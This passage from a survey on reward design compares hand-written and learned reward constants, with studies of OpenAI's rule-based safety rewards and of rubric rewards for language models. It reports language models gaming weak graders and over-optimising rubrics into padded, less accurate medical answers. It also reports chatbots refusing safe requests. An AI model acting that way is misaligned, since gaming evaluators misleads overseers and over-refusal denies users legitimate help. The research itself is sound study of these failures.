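If the algorithm also fits β, the reliability number in the exponential rule, it solves 1 / (1 + exp(−β)) = 0.8 and gets β = 1.39. The model then predicts that the owner will choose the higher-scoring route 80% of the time, as the owner does. A designer who compares the predicted percentages with the real ones finds no discrepancy and concludes that the owner gets one answer in five wrong, even though the owner made no mistakes. If β is fixed in advance, the weights shrink instead, because only the product of β and the reward affects the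 predictions.

So far this condition rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Tien and colleagues added errors to the answers but didn't fit a noise parameter, so their results don't test the condition. They did find that with fewer than 3% of the answers wrong, the learned rewards predicted new comparisons as well as before or better, but the agents trained on them did far worse. The noise term in Zhou and Li's method for reward machines could hide a wrong machine in the same way.

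### Strong optimisation

All these faults can go unnoticed until an agent trains on the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the effect in five environments. In each, the training reward correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of a sensible starting policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The column for restrained training shows agents that were also penalised for departing from the situations and actions typical of the starting policy.

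| Environment | Fault in the reward | Starting policy | Unrestrained training | Restrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Political cost is missing | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | Cost of insulin replaces health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | Small learned reward replaces a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
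| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes that only look watered count | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Unrestrained training made the agent worse than the starting policy every time. In the traffic simulation, higher average speeds normally go with shorter journeys. But the trained cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so recordings of normal traffic would not have revealed the fault.

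Most of these rewards had constants set by hand, so the table shows the effect of optimisation, not absorption. The restrained agents trained on the same faulty rewards but still did better than the starting policy in all five environments. The outcome therefore depends as much on how far the agent moves from familiar behaviour as on the fault itself. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar pattern across many environments, where optimising an imperfect reward often improves the true one up to a critical point and then lowers it.

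### When a wrong structure does no harm

An omission is harmless if the agent can't break the link between the missing quantity and the listed one. A delivery van's reward might count litres of diesel and leave out carbon dioxide. Burning a litre of diesel releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so the learned weight on fuel can account for both however the van drives. The courier's link between braking and near-misses depended on driving style, which training changed. For each learned constant, it helps to check whether physics or habit links the quantity it weights to any missing quantity it may also reflect.

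Limiting an agent's choices has a similar effect. If the courier could only choose between two streets, and the learned reward ranked those two correctly, errors about swerving would never matter. A wrong reward can even be good enough to train on. With the restraint, the tomato robot earned more true reward (9.17) than agents trained on the true reward itself (8.54), presumably because the starting policy helped guide it.

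A reward that differs from an expert's isn't necessarily wrong. In Gran Turismo, GPT-4o's best rewards still differed from GT Sophy's after tuning, yet some agents trained on them beat GT Sophy while staying within limits on collisions and time off the track based on how GT Sophy's own agents drove.

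## What happens when the structure is a list of criteria for a language model?

Software can measure a car's progress or count its collisions, but deciding whether a written answer contains an apology or makes the urgent advice clear requires reading it. In current systems, a second language model reads the answer and judges it against the criteria. That model's mistakes enter the reward, along with any faults in the criteria and their weights.

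### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built at OpenAI. The team wanted a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Their written policy has three types of response. If a user requests malware, the chatbot should give a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that it can't help. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts, it should give a soft refusal, with an empathetic apology and gentle encouragement to seek help. If a user asks about stealing a base in baseball, it should answer fully.

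The method turns this policy into a reward in five steps:

1. Researchers break the policy down into 21 propositions, each a statement about an answer that is either true or false. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, or that it criticizes the user.
2. A grader, which is a language model with instructions and a few examples, answers yes or no for each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature.
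3. Software combines these probabilities into the probabilities of five classes, from an ideal answer to one with disallowed content. Together with the relevant propositions, this makes 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for full answers.
4. A language model writes four answers to each of about 6,700 requests. For a hard refusal, these are an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. The rules in the policy determine their ranking.
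5. An algorithm fits the weights of the features to these rankings.

The features don't make up the whole reward. The chatbot already had a reward model, a neural network that had learned from people's comparisons how helpful an answer is, and the new terms are added to its score:

R_total(p, a) = R_model(p, a) + w₁φ₁(p, a) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, a)

Here p is the request, a is the answer, each φ is a feature and each w is a learned weight. For every pair of answers to the same request, with a ranked above b, the algorithm calculates a hinge loss:

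max(0, 1 + R_total(p, b) − R_total(p, a))

The loss is zero when the better answer leads by at least one point. If it leads by only 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 3. Minimising the average loss takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per response type were enough for a low error rate.

Mu and colleagues had noticed that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions than when they rate an answer against a long policy. People labelled only 518 answers, and the researchers used those labels to improve the grader's prompts, not to fit the weights. On the labelled answers, their largest grader averaged about 93.6% accuracy and their smallest averaged 43.8%.

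The researchers compared the method with training on human ratings, where annotators followed the same policy and scored answers from 1 to 7. Members of the research team then judged the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
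| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused about 15% of the safe requests. Its first version had refused every safe request in the test set, because too few ratings marked a refusal as the wrong response. The researchers corrected that imbalance before the comparison, but the result may still depend partly on how well they balanced the two sets of data.

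They also tried weights set by hand: 1 for an ideal answer, −1 for disallowed content, and a third or minus a third for the classes in between. In medium-sized models, F1 was 93.1 with these weights, 92.9 with weights ten times as large and 94.1 with learned weights. These differences were about as large as the standard errors. The share of refusals in the ideal style was 2.9% with the original hand-set weights, 67.5% with the larger ones and 76.7% with the learned ones. Most of that improvement came from giving the rules more weight relative to the existing reward model, which a designer can do without learning the weights from data.

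### What the fitted weights measure

Because the loss depends on the total reward, the weights also correct for peculiarities of the existing reward model. Suppose two refusals differ only in whether they criticize the user. If the existing model scores the judgmental refusal 2 points above the polite one, the weight on that proposition has to be −3 or lower to bring the loss to zero. If it scores the judgmental refusal 1 point below the polite one, a weight of 0 is enough. The policy is the same in both cases, so a reader can't infer from the weight how bad the policy's authors consider judgmental language.

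The weight doesn't have a unique value either, since −3, −4 and −10 all give zero loss in the first case. Mu and colleagues penalized large weights and chose the strongest penalty that didn't raise the error on test data, so the size of each weight also depends on that choice.

Adding rules to an existing reward model helps when a proposition describes the model's fault. One reward model had learned from the human ratings to favour refusals, and adding the rules reduced unnecessary refusals by about 16 percentage points. Adding them to another model, which had been trained on outdated safety data, reduced unnecessary refusals by about 10 points.

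A fault that no proposition describes is harder to correct. Suppose the existing model overrates cheerful answers, and most cheerful answers in the synthetic data also change the subject. The fit will absorb the fault by raising the penalty for changing the subject until the rankings are correct. A cheerful answer that stays on the subject will still get an undeserved bonus, which the chatbot can learn to exploit.

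### A test drawn from the same policy

The researchers tested the fitted reward on 880 held-out requests. With the largest grader, the reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in only 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for full answers. These low rates show that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce the policy. Mu and colleagues suggest adding features or using a more flexible formula if the error rate is high.

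A rule missing from the policy would not raise the error rate, because the same policy determines the rankings in both sets. In one of their experiments, which included messages about self-harm, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. The researchers noticed this, and under their policy an ideal soft refusal provides no such resources. If they had overlooked it, no proposition would have covered phone numbers. The synthetic "ideal" answers could have included the US number, the held-out rankings would also have treated those answers as ideal, and the error rate could have stayed at about 0.5%.

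The grader's mistakes can also give answers the wrong rank in both the fitting data and the test data. This can happen because the software used the same rule-based grading, along with other filters, to check that each synthetic answer had the intended flaws.

Evidence from outside the policy is more informative. The researchers ran Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, on answers to 790 unsafe requests from real conversations. It classified 95.2% of the answers as safe after training with rule-based rewards, 98.8% after training on human ratings and 85.7% without safety training. This supports the claim that the rules made the chatbot safer, but Llama Guard checks only for unsafe content, so it wouldn't detect an unhelpful phone number.

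### Who sets the weights in a rubric?

Rubrics extend this approach to open-ended questions in medicine, science and writing, usually with a separate list of criteria for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the score of an answer as

R = [Σ wₖgₖ + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|,

where gₖ is 1 if the grader finds that criterion k is true of the answer and 0 if not. The first sum covers desired properties, which have positive weights, and the second covers faults, which have negative ones. An answer that meets every desired criterion and avoids every fault scores 1.

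The rubrics they examined have about 26 criteria per question, many of which apply only to that question. An algorithm can't learn a separate weight for a criterion that appears only once, so whoever writes the rubric usually sets the weights too. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, assigned fixed points to essential and optional criteria.

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EcomWriteBench*, avoid this problem by reusing criteria. They defined 37 writing abilities for 69 tasks in online retail, such as product descriptions and replies to customers, and listed which abilities matter for each task. Three language models score most abilities from 0 to 10, and software checks the rest. People who work in retail compared pairs of answers, and the algorithm chose non-negative weights w that minimise

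Σ max(0, 1 − w·Δ)²,

where Δ holds the differences in ability scores, after rescaling, between the preferred answer and the other one. It first fits one set of weights to all tasks. Each of the 13 categories of task then gets its own weights, with a penalty for departing from the general ones, and each task gets its own with a penalty for departing from its category's. A task with few comparisons therefore stays close to similar tasks.

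The table shows how often the weighted score ranked the preferred answer higher. The algorithm had other comparisons from the same task for the middle column but none for the last.

| Weights | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all abilities | 82.52% | 82.59% |
| Learned, one set for all tasks | 85.15% | 84.64% |
| Learned for each category | 87.09% | 84.84% |
| Learned for each task | 88.96% | – |

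Learning the weights for each task removed over a third of the errors made with equal weights. On new tasks the gain was only about 2 points, so a designer can't assume that weights learned on one task will suit another.

The remaining errors are evidence about the structure. Liang and colleagues kept only pairs on which the annotators agreed unanimously. When they fitted the final weights to all of these pairs, the score ranked nearly one in ten of them in the opposite order to the annotators. Careless answers can't easily explain unanimous preferences, so the graders' scores, the list of abilities or the weighted sum probably lacks something. Part of the misfit may come from the penalties, which hold the weights close to one another. With noisier comparisons, a designer might have attributed all of the misfit to human error.

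The comparisons can also leave an important weight almost undetermined. The 15 language models in the benchmark have average safety scores between 9.31 and 9.84. If the compared answers were about equally safe, people's preferences would contain little evidence about how much safety matters. That may not affect a benchmark much, but a model trained on the score could learn to write answers that are less safe than any in the comparisons. Liang and colleagues used the weights only to compare existing models.

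Weights set by people also have problems. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work such as reports and half for command-line tasks. Five raters marked each criterion as essential or not. If n raters call a criterion essential, its validity ratio is (n − 2.5)/2.5, which runs from −1 to 1. The average correlation between these ratios and the size of the weights was only 0.195. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics for which it could be calculated, meaning that in those 10 the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight.

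The five raters were personas played by a language model, so the 10 rubrics show a disagreement between human authors and a language model, and the model may be wrong. In a short rubric, a slightly negative correlation could also arise by chance.

The study's other measures depend less on the exact ranking. An answer that fails the lightest of the essential criteria and meets all the others keeps 95% of its score on average. Aich and colleagues also moved weight from essential criteria to inessential ones without changing any of the text. They had designed 17 measures of rubric quality, mainly to assess the criteria, and only the one whose formula includes the weights changed. People who review only the wording of a rubric would also miss the misplaced weight.

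### When the grader is wrong

Training exposes errors in all three parts of a rubric reward: the grader, the weights and the list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues separated grader error from the rest. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Because the criteria and weights were identical, they can't explain a gap between these models' scores and the training grader's.

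They measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the grader from one checkpoint to the next, by weight, all three reference models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

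The two graders made similar kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic instead of the required point. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of 53,447 cases.

Learned weights can partly compensate for a bad grader. If the grader often misjudges one criterion, its verdicts on that criterion predict people's preferences poorly, so the criterion gets less weight in the fit. The weight then reflects both how important the criterion is and how easy it is to grade, and a reader can't separate the two. The weight also depends on the grader's error rate on the recorded answers, so if that rate rises during training, as it did with the weak grader, the weight becomes too high for the later answers.

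Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make such errors harder to exploit by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. All the answers to a question lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that fools the grader on one criterion adds no reward on steps that omit that criterion.

Models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the answers. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest trained model on questions from other benchmarks. The later scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

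| Criteria removed per step | Medicine, best score | Medicine, later score | Science, best score | Science, later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best scores, but it slowed the decline that followed without stopping it. It also reduced the share of criteria that the training grader accepted and the stronger model rejected. In science, the higher dropout setting reduced that share from 37.3% to 29.5%. But Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once.

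Random removal works less well when a rubric has redundant criteria. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed on only a quarter of the steps. A variant that removes similar criteria together removes the shared requirement half the time, and it raised the stronger model's scores further at every model size.

Dropout adds no criteria and, averaged over many steps, leaves the relative weights unchanged. Its benefit comes from the variation between steps, though the study describes its theoretical explanation for that benefit as only an intuition. POW3R, a method that instead changes the weights to favor criteria on which the current answers differ most, did worse. In medicine its later score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, possibly because the answers differ most on the criteria that the model is beginning to exploit. POW3R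 sets its weights from the grader's verdicts, not from people's preferences, so this result doesn't show that weights fitted to preferences would also fail.

### When criteria are missing

A strong grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader against the same model before training. The three reference models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

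The likely explanation lies in the rubrics. Criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, and it met a slightly smaller share of the second kind. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. A rubric's author who can list the facts an answer should mention still can't list every way it might mislead. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes from single training runs. Models also did all the judging.

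Reweighting could help with part of this. The rubrics contain some criteria about errors, and a fit to overall preferences would probably give them more than 8.6% of the weight. But if no criterion concerns length or relevance, the fit can discourage padding only by lowering the weights on criteria that long answers tend to meet, which would also discourage the completeness those criteria were meant to reward. If weights can't be negative, as in Liang and colleagues' method, the fit can lower them only to zero.

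Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. It compares the probability the model assigns to certain answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. The gap narrowed as the model improved, then stopped narrowing at about the point where the reference models' scores peaked, while the weak grader's scores were still rising. The measure is therefore useful for detecting grader error. It can't be expected to detect a missing criterion, because it measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it has the rubric.

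### Easy criteria that make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces the reversal and traces part of it to the weighted sum. A four-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by doctors, for whether the answer gets the main decision right. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which is that the referral not be buried in a long text.

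A simplified rubric for chest pain shows how this can happen. It gives one point each for telling the user to call an ambulance, naming a heart attack as a possible cause, advising rest, recommending a later check-up and recommending a better diet. An answer that includes everything except the ambulance scores 4 out of 5. An answer that meets only the first three criteria scores 3, although it is the one that might save the patient.

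Before any training, the experimenters measured this incentive by editing the model's answers. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless rephrasing changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

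R = Σ Wₖ · (product of qᵢ over group k) / Σ Wₖ

Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, and Wₖ is the total weight of group k. In the chest-pain rubric, the criteria about the ambulance, the heart attack and rest could form one group, and the other two criteria another. The answer that leaves out the ambulance now scores 2 out of 5, and the answer with only the first three points still scores 3.

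Grouping also changes how much the model gains from improving on each item. Suppose it mentions the ambulance in 10% of its answers and each of the other two items in that group in 90%, independently of one another. Under the weighted sum, raising any of these probabilities by a given amount increases the expected reward equally. Under the grouped reward, the expected reward rises by 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 per unit of probability for the ambulance and by 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 for each of the others.

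Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Such a clause adds a requirement that the original list lacked, so ProRubric changes the content of the rubric as well as the formula. The experiments tested the two changes separately:

| Reward used in training | Doctors' criteria | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
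| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A grader that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, so the strict all-or-nothing rule may not be what matters. In all these versions, the model no longer gets a fixed reward for each separate criterion. Limiting the length of the answers recovered almost nothing.

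Every trained version in the table scored far below the untrained model on the doctors' criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to trade-offs between groups, whose scores are still added together. In the chest-pain rubric, three more lifestyle criteria would let the answer without the ambulance win again, by 5 to 3. But a single group allows no such trade-offs, and it did no better, so they are unlikely to explain most of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that criteria are missing, remains plausible, although the failure clauses added only about 2 points.

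In principle, a weight can also prevent easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one. In the five-item rubric, any weight above 2 on the ambulance puts the right answer first. With the three extra lifestyle criteria, the weight has to exceed 5. A weight learned from ordinary answers may not be that large. If the compared answers usually differ only in whether they mention the ambulance, a weight of 1 fits them all. Training then produces answers that include every easy item but omit the ambulance, and a weight of 1 is too small to rank these below the right answer. The study tried only one alternative weighting, so its score of 25.3 doesn't rule out a better one.

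The effect also depends on the subject. Under the weighted sum, the equivalent scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten ones.

### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to add missing criteria to a rubric. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there. The process repeats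 for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three in a row without a change.

This resembles Solar-Lezama's loop of proposals and counterexamples, except that each counterexample changes the structure and not the constants. All criteria have equal weight throughout. On nine sets of paired answers, the rubrics ranked 77.09% of pairs correctly, up from 70.11%, and the best competing method reached 73.97%. The rubrics hardly grew (on one benchmark, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66), so most of the improvement came from more precise criteria.

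Writing out the bad answers improved accuracy. When the model only described possible defects, accuracy reached just 71.69%, and on two of the nine sets it fell below that of the unrevised rubrics, perhaps because some of the repairs penalized good answers. Three small models trained on the repaired rubrics beat models trained on other rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons. They led on every measure that corrects for length or style, so longer answers alone don't explain their advantage.

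Unlike Solar-Lezama's loop, this one has no full specification to check against. It relies instead on the judge that confirms the defects, and Yang and colleagues point out that the judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric. If the judge misses a defect, the loop produces no counterexample and the gap stays. A US hotline number in an answer to a user in another country could pass the whole process if the judge, like the annotators at OpenAI, treated it as good advice.

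## Does the split leave less error than writing or learning the whole reward?

The alternatives to the split bring errors of their own, so a wrong structure isn't by itself a reason to avoid the split. Without it, a designer has to either guess the constants as well as write the structure, or let an algorithm learn the whole reward from a much larger set of examples.

### Approximation error and estimation error

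Statisticians divide the error of a fitted model into two parts. Approximation error is the gap between the true reward and the best completion of the sketch. Estimation error is the gap between that best completion and the one an algorithm finds from limited, noisy examples. For a weighted sum with d constants, fitted by least squares to n scored runs, the expected squared error on runs like those is

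A + σ²d / n,

where A is the approximation error and σ² is the variance of the noise in the scores. Extra features can lower A, but each one adds σ²/n to the estimation error.

Suppose people's scores are typically off by 2 points, so σ² is 4. A sketch with 5 features leaves out part of the task, so its A is 0.5, while a flexible reward with 100 features leaves out nothing, so its A is 0. If a designer keeps the 5 features but guesses their weights, the guesses add 1 to the squared error, for a total of 1.5 however many examples there are.

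| Scored runs | Hand-written, guessed weights | Sketch, learned weights | Flexible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Undetermined |
| 200 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Guessing has the least error with ten examples, but the sketch has the least with 200. The flexible reward overtakes the sketch at about 760 examples, because more data can't reduce the 0.5 in the sketch's error. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but they involve the same tradeoff.

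The formula applies only to runs that resemble the examples. For the courier robot, A was zero on the recorded trips, yet the learned reward was 12 points too high on the optimised trip. Flexible rewards have the same weakness. Tien and colleagues trained networks that predicted more than 92% of new comparisons correctly, but agents trained with those networks still failed.

### How well do people guess constants?

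In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The researchers supplied the structure, with one constant for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. This structure can express the task exactly, with a reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

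Even so, 53% of the participants submitted constants that favoured the wrong behaviour in some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these rewards, an agent can do better by never eating, although their order looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. If it makes a round trip to the food, it earns at most 2.7 on the way there and about 10 while it eats, since thirst returns after ten steps on average, and then loses 9 on the way back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most participants (83%) had ranked the four states by how good each seemed, and only 30% mentioned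 how rewards add up over time.

Trial and error also tied the constants to a particular learning algorithm. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did far better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One tried constants that scored 138,092 over all of training but submitted others that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The researchers replaced the participants' own algorithms for this test, so the rejected rewards weren't necessarily better in the setting where people compared them. But a separate experiment with 5,196 sets of constants also suggests that the best choice depends on the learning setup. The sets' ranking at one discount on later rewards had almost no relation to their ranking at another (a correlation of 0.07).

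### Guessed and learned weights on the same features

A fairer test of the split compares weights set by people with weights learned by algorithms for the same reward structure. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft should touch down between two flags. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set the weights on the reward's eight features by hand, guided by an expert's choices between pairs of landings. Six of them also saw an alignment score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well their reward's ranking of the pairs matched the expert's. The researchers then fitted the weights to 148 of the expert's choices, using either the usual loss function or Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the alignment score.

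| Source of the weights | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| People, without the alignment score | 20% |
| People, with the alignment score | 63% |
| Algorithm, usual loss | 50% |
| Algorithm, Soft-TAC | 70% |
| The simulator's default reward | 100% |

Soft-TAC was significantly better than unguided people but not significantly better than people who saw the score. The groups were small, and the algorithm had more data, since participants saw only 15 of the 148 pairs. The last row matters most for the split because it shows that the remaining error here was in the constants. The default reward uses the same eight features and always succeeds, so constants that work exist, but the algorithm didn't find them.

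The choice of loss function can matter as much as the data. In Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues fitted only one reward weight, the one on progress along the track, to 1,429 comparisons between laps. The default weight was 1.0, the usual loss gave 0.5, and Soft-TAC gave 7.0. Agents averaged 276.0 seconds per lap with the default weight, 277.7 with the weight from the usual loss, and 270.7 with the weight from Soft-TAC, so the weight learned with the usual loss was worse than the default.

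Comparisons that the reward got wrong kept the weight low under the usual loss, while Soft-TAC largely ignored them. Software had labelled the laps by their times, so careless judges can't explain these errors. They more likely came from the rest of the reward, whose weights stayed fixed. Ignoring those comparisons made the agent faster, but they were also the evidence that something else in the reward conflicted with lap time.

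### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published rewards often combine guessed constants with a questionable structure. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents. Nine of the rewards were described in enough detail to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the higher total reward to the car that crashed.

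A stricter check is to calculate the crash rate above which parking scores better than driving. Suppose parking earns 0 points, a completed trip of one kilometre earns 10 and a trip that ends in a crash loses 90. Driving then breaks even with parking at nine completed trips per crash, or one crash every 9.5 kilometres. To move the break-even point to one crash every 100,000 kilometres, the loss would have to be about a million points. Few people would arrive at such a number by trying values and watching the agent.

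All nine rewards allowed more crashes than Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. A low crash penalty can also be deliberate, because a severe one may teach a beginner agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

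Learning the crash penalty would solve only part of the problem. A single comparison showing that parking is better than crashing would correct the seven rewards that rank crashing above parking. But recordings of competent drivers contain hardly any crashes, so they only put a lower limit on the penalty. To find its size, an algorithm would need evidence about tiny risks, such as whether someone would make a trip with a one-in-100,000 chance of a crash.

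The reviewed rewards had structural faults too. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits of good driving instead of its results, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Careful drivers seldom change lanes, so weights learned from their driving might keep that penalty.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a model writes rewards and revises them based on how the trained agents perform. It reports that most of the rewards were weighted sums and that later rounds of revision mainly changed the coefficients, which probably explains why extra rounds helped less and less.

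Those methods typically rely on a benchmark score, and tuning constants can't correct a fault in the score. In two tasks where a simulated humanoid should walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two human raters found that all nine moved unnaturally. An agent that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

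### Teaching a missing feature separately

Zhou and Li's sketches beat methods without a sketch, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards balanced safety and helpfulness better than human ratings did, but neither comparison isolates the value of a single feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) came closer to doing so. In its example, a person wants a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. After one demonstration, an algorithm that learns the whole reward might just as easily conclude that the person likes curved paths. In the paper's method, the person first teaches the robot the distance to the laptop as a feature, and the robot then learns how much weight to give it.

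To teach the feature, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable. Along this path, called a feature trace, the feature's value should only fall. A neural network learns from every pair of positions on the trace. Training applies the exponential rule to feature values instead of rewards and raises the probability that the earlier position has the higher value.

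A trace with 31 positions yields 465 pairs of positions, so a few traces provide many pairs to learn from. An additional term gives all the starting points similar values, and does the same for the end points. The person then pushes the arm while it carries out the task, and the algorithm uses this correction to set the feature's weight. People therefore still choose the features, but nobody has to write a formula for the new one.

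In the main experiment, the arm had two features and lacked a third. The competing method had the same two features and learned a neural-network reward end to end from demonstrations, which contained about twice as many positions as the traces. Bobu and colleagues compared both rewards with the true one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data. Teaching the missing feature separately gave a more accurate reward with any number of examples from one to ten (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). This result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the F statistic doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The arm's routes were also better (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

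Twelve novices with technical backgrounds then taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features led to better rewards than end-to-end learning (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001), even though the end-to-end method used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. An expert also supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the novices taught only the features.

The advantage was less certain when the arm started with no features. With features taught by experts, the rewards were again more accurate overall (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001). But when the task depended only on height above the table, end-to-end learning eventually did well and produced equally good routes. When novices had taught all the features, the method had no significant advantage. Each feature contained some error, and combining several probably cancelled the benefit of the structure. Bobu and colleagues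 attribute part of the problem to the awkward simulator.

These experiments favour structure in one respect. The true reward was always a weighted sum of quantities that the researchers had named, and they told the novices which ones to teach, so approximation error could come only from imprecise teaching, not from a missing feature. The network also picked up accidental correlations when it had both positions and orientations, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of them, which required knowing what the feature was about.

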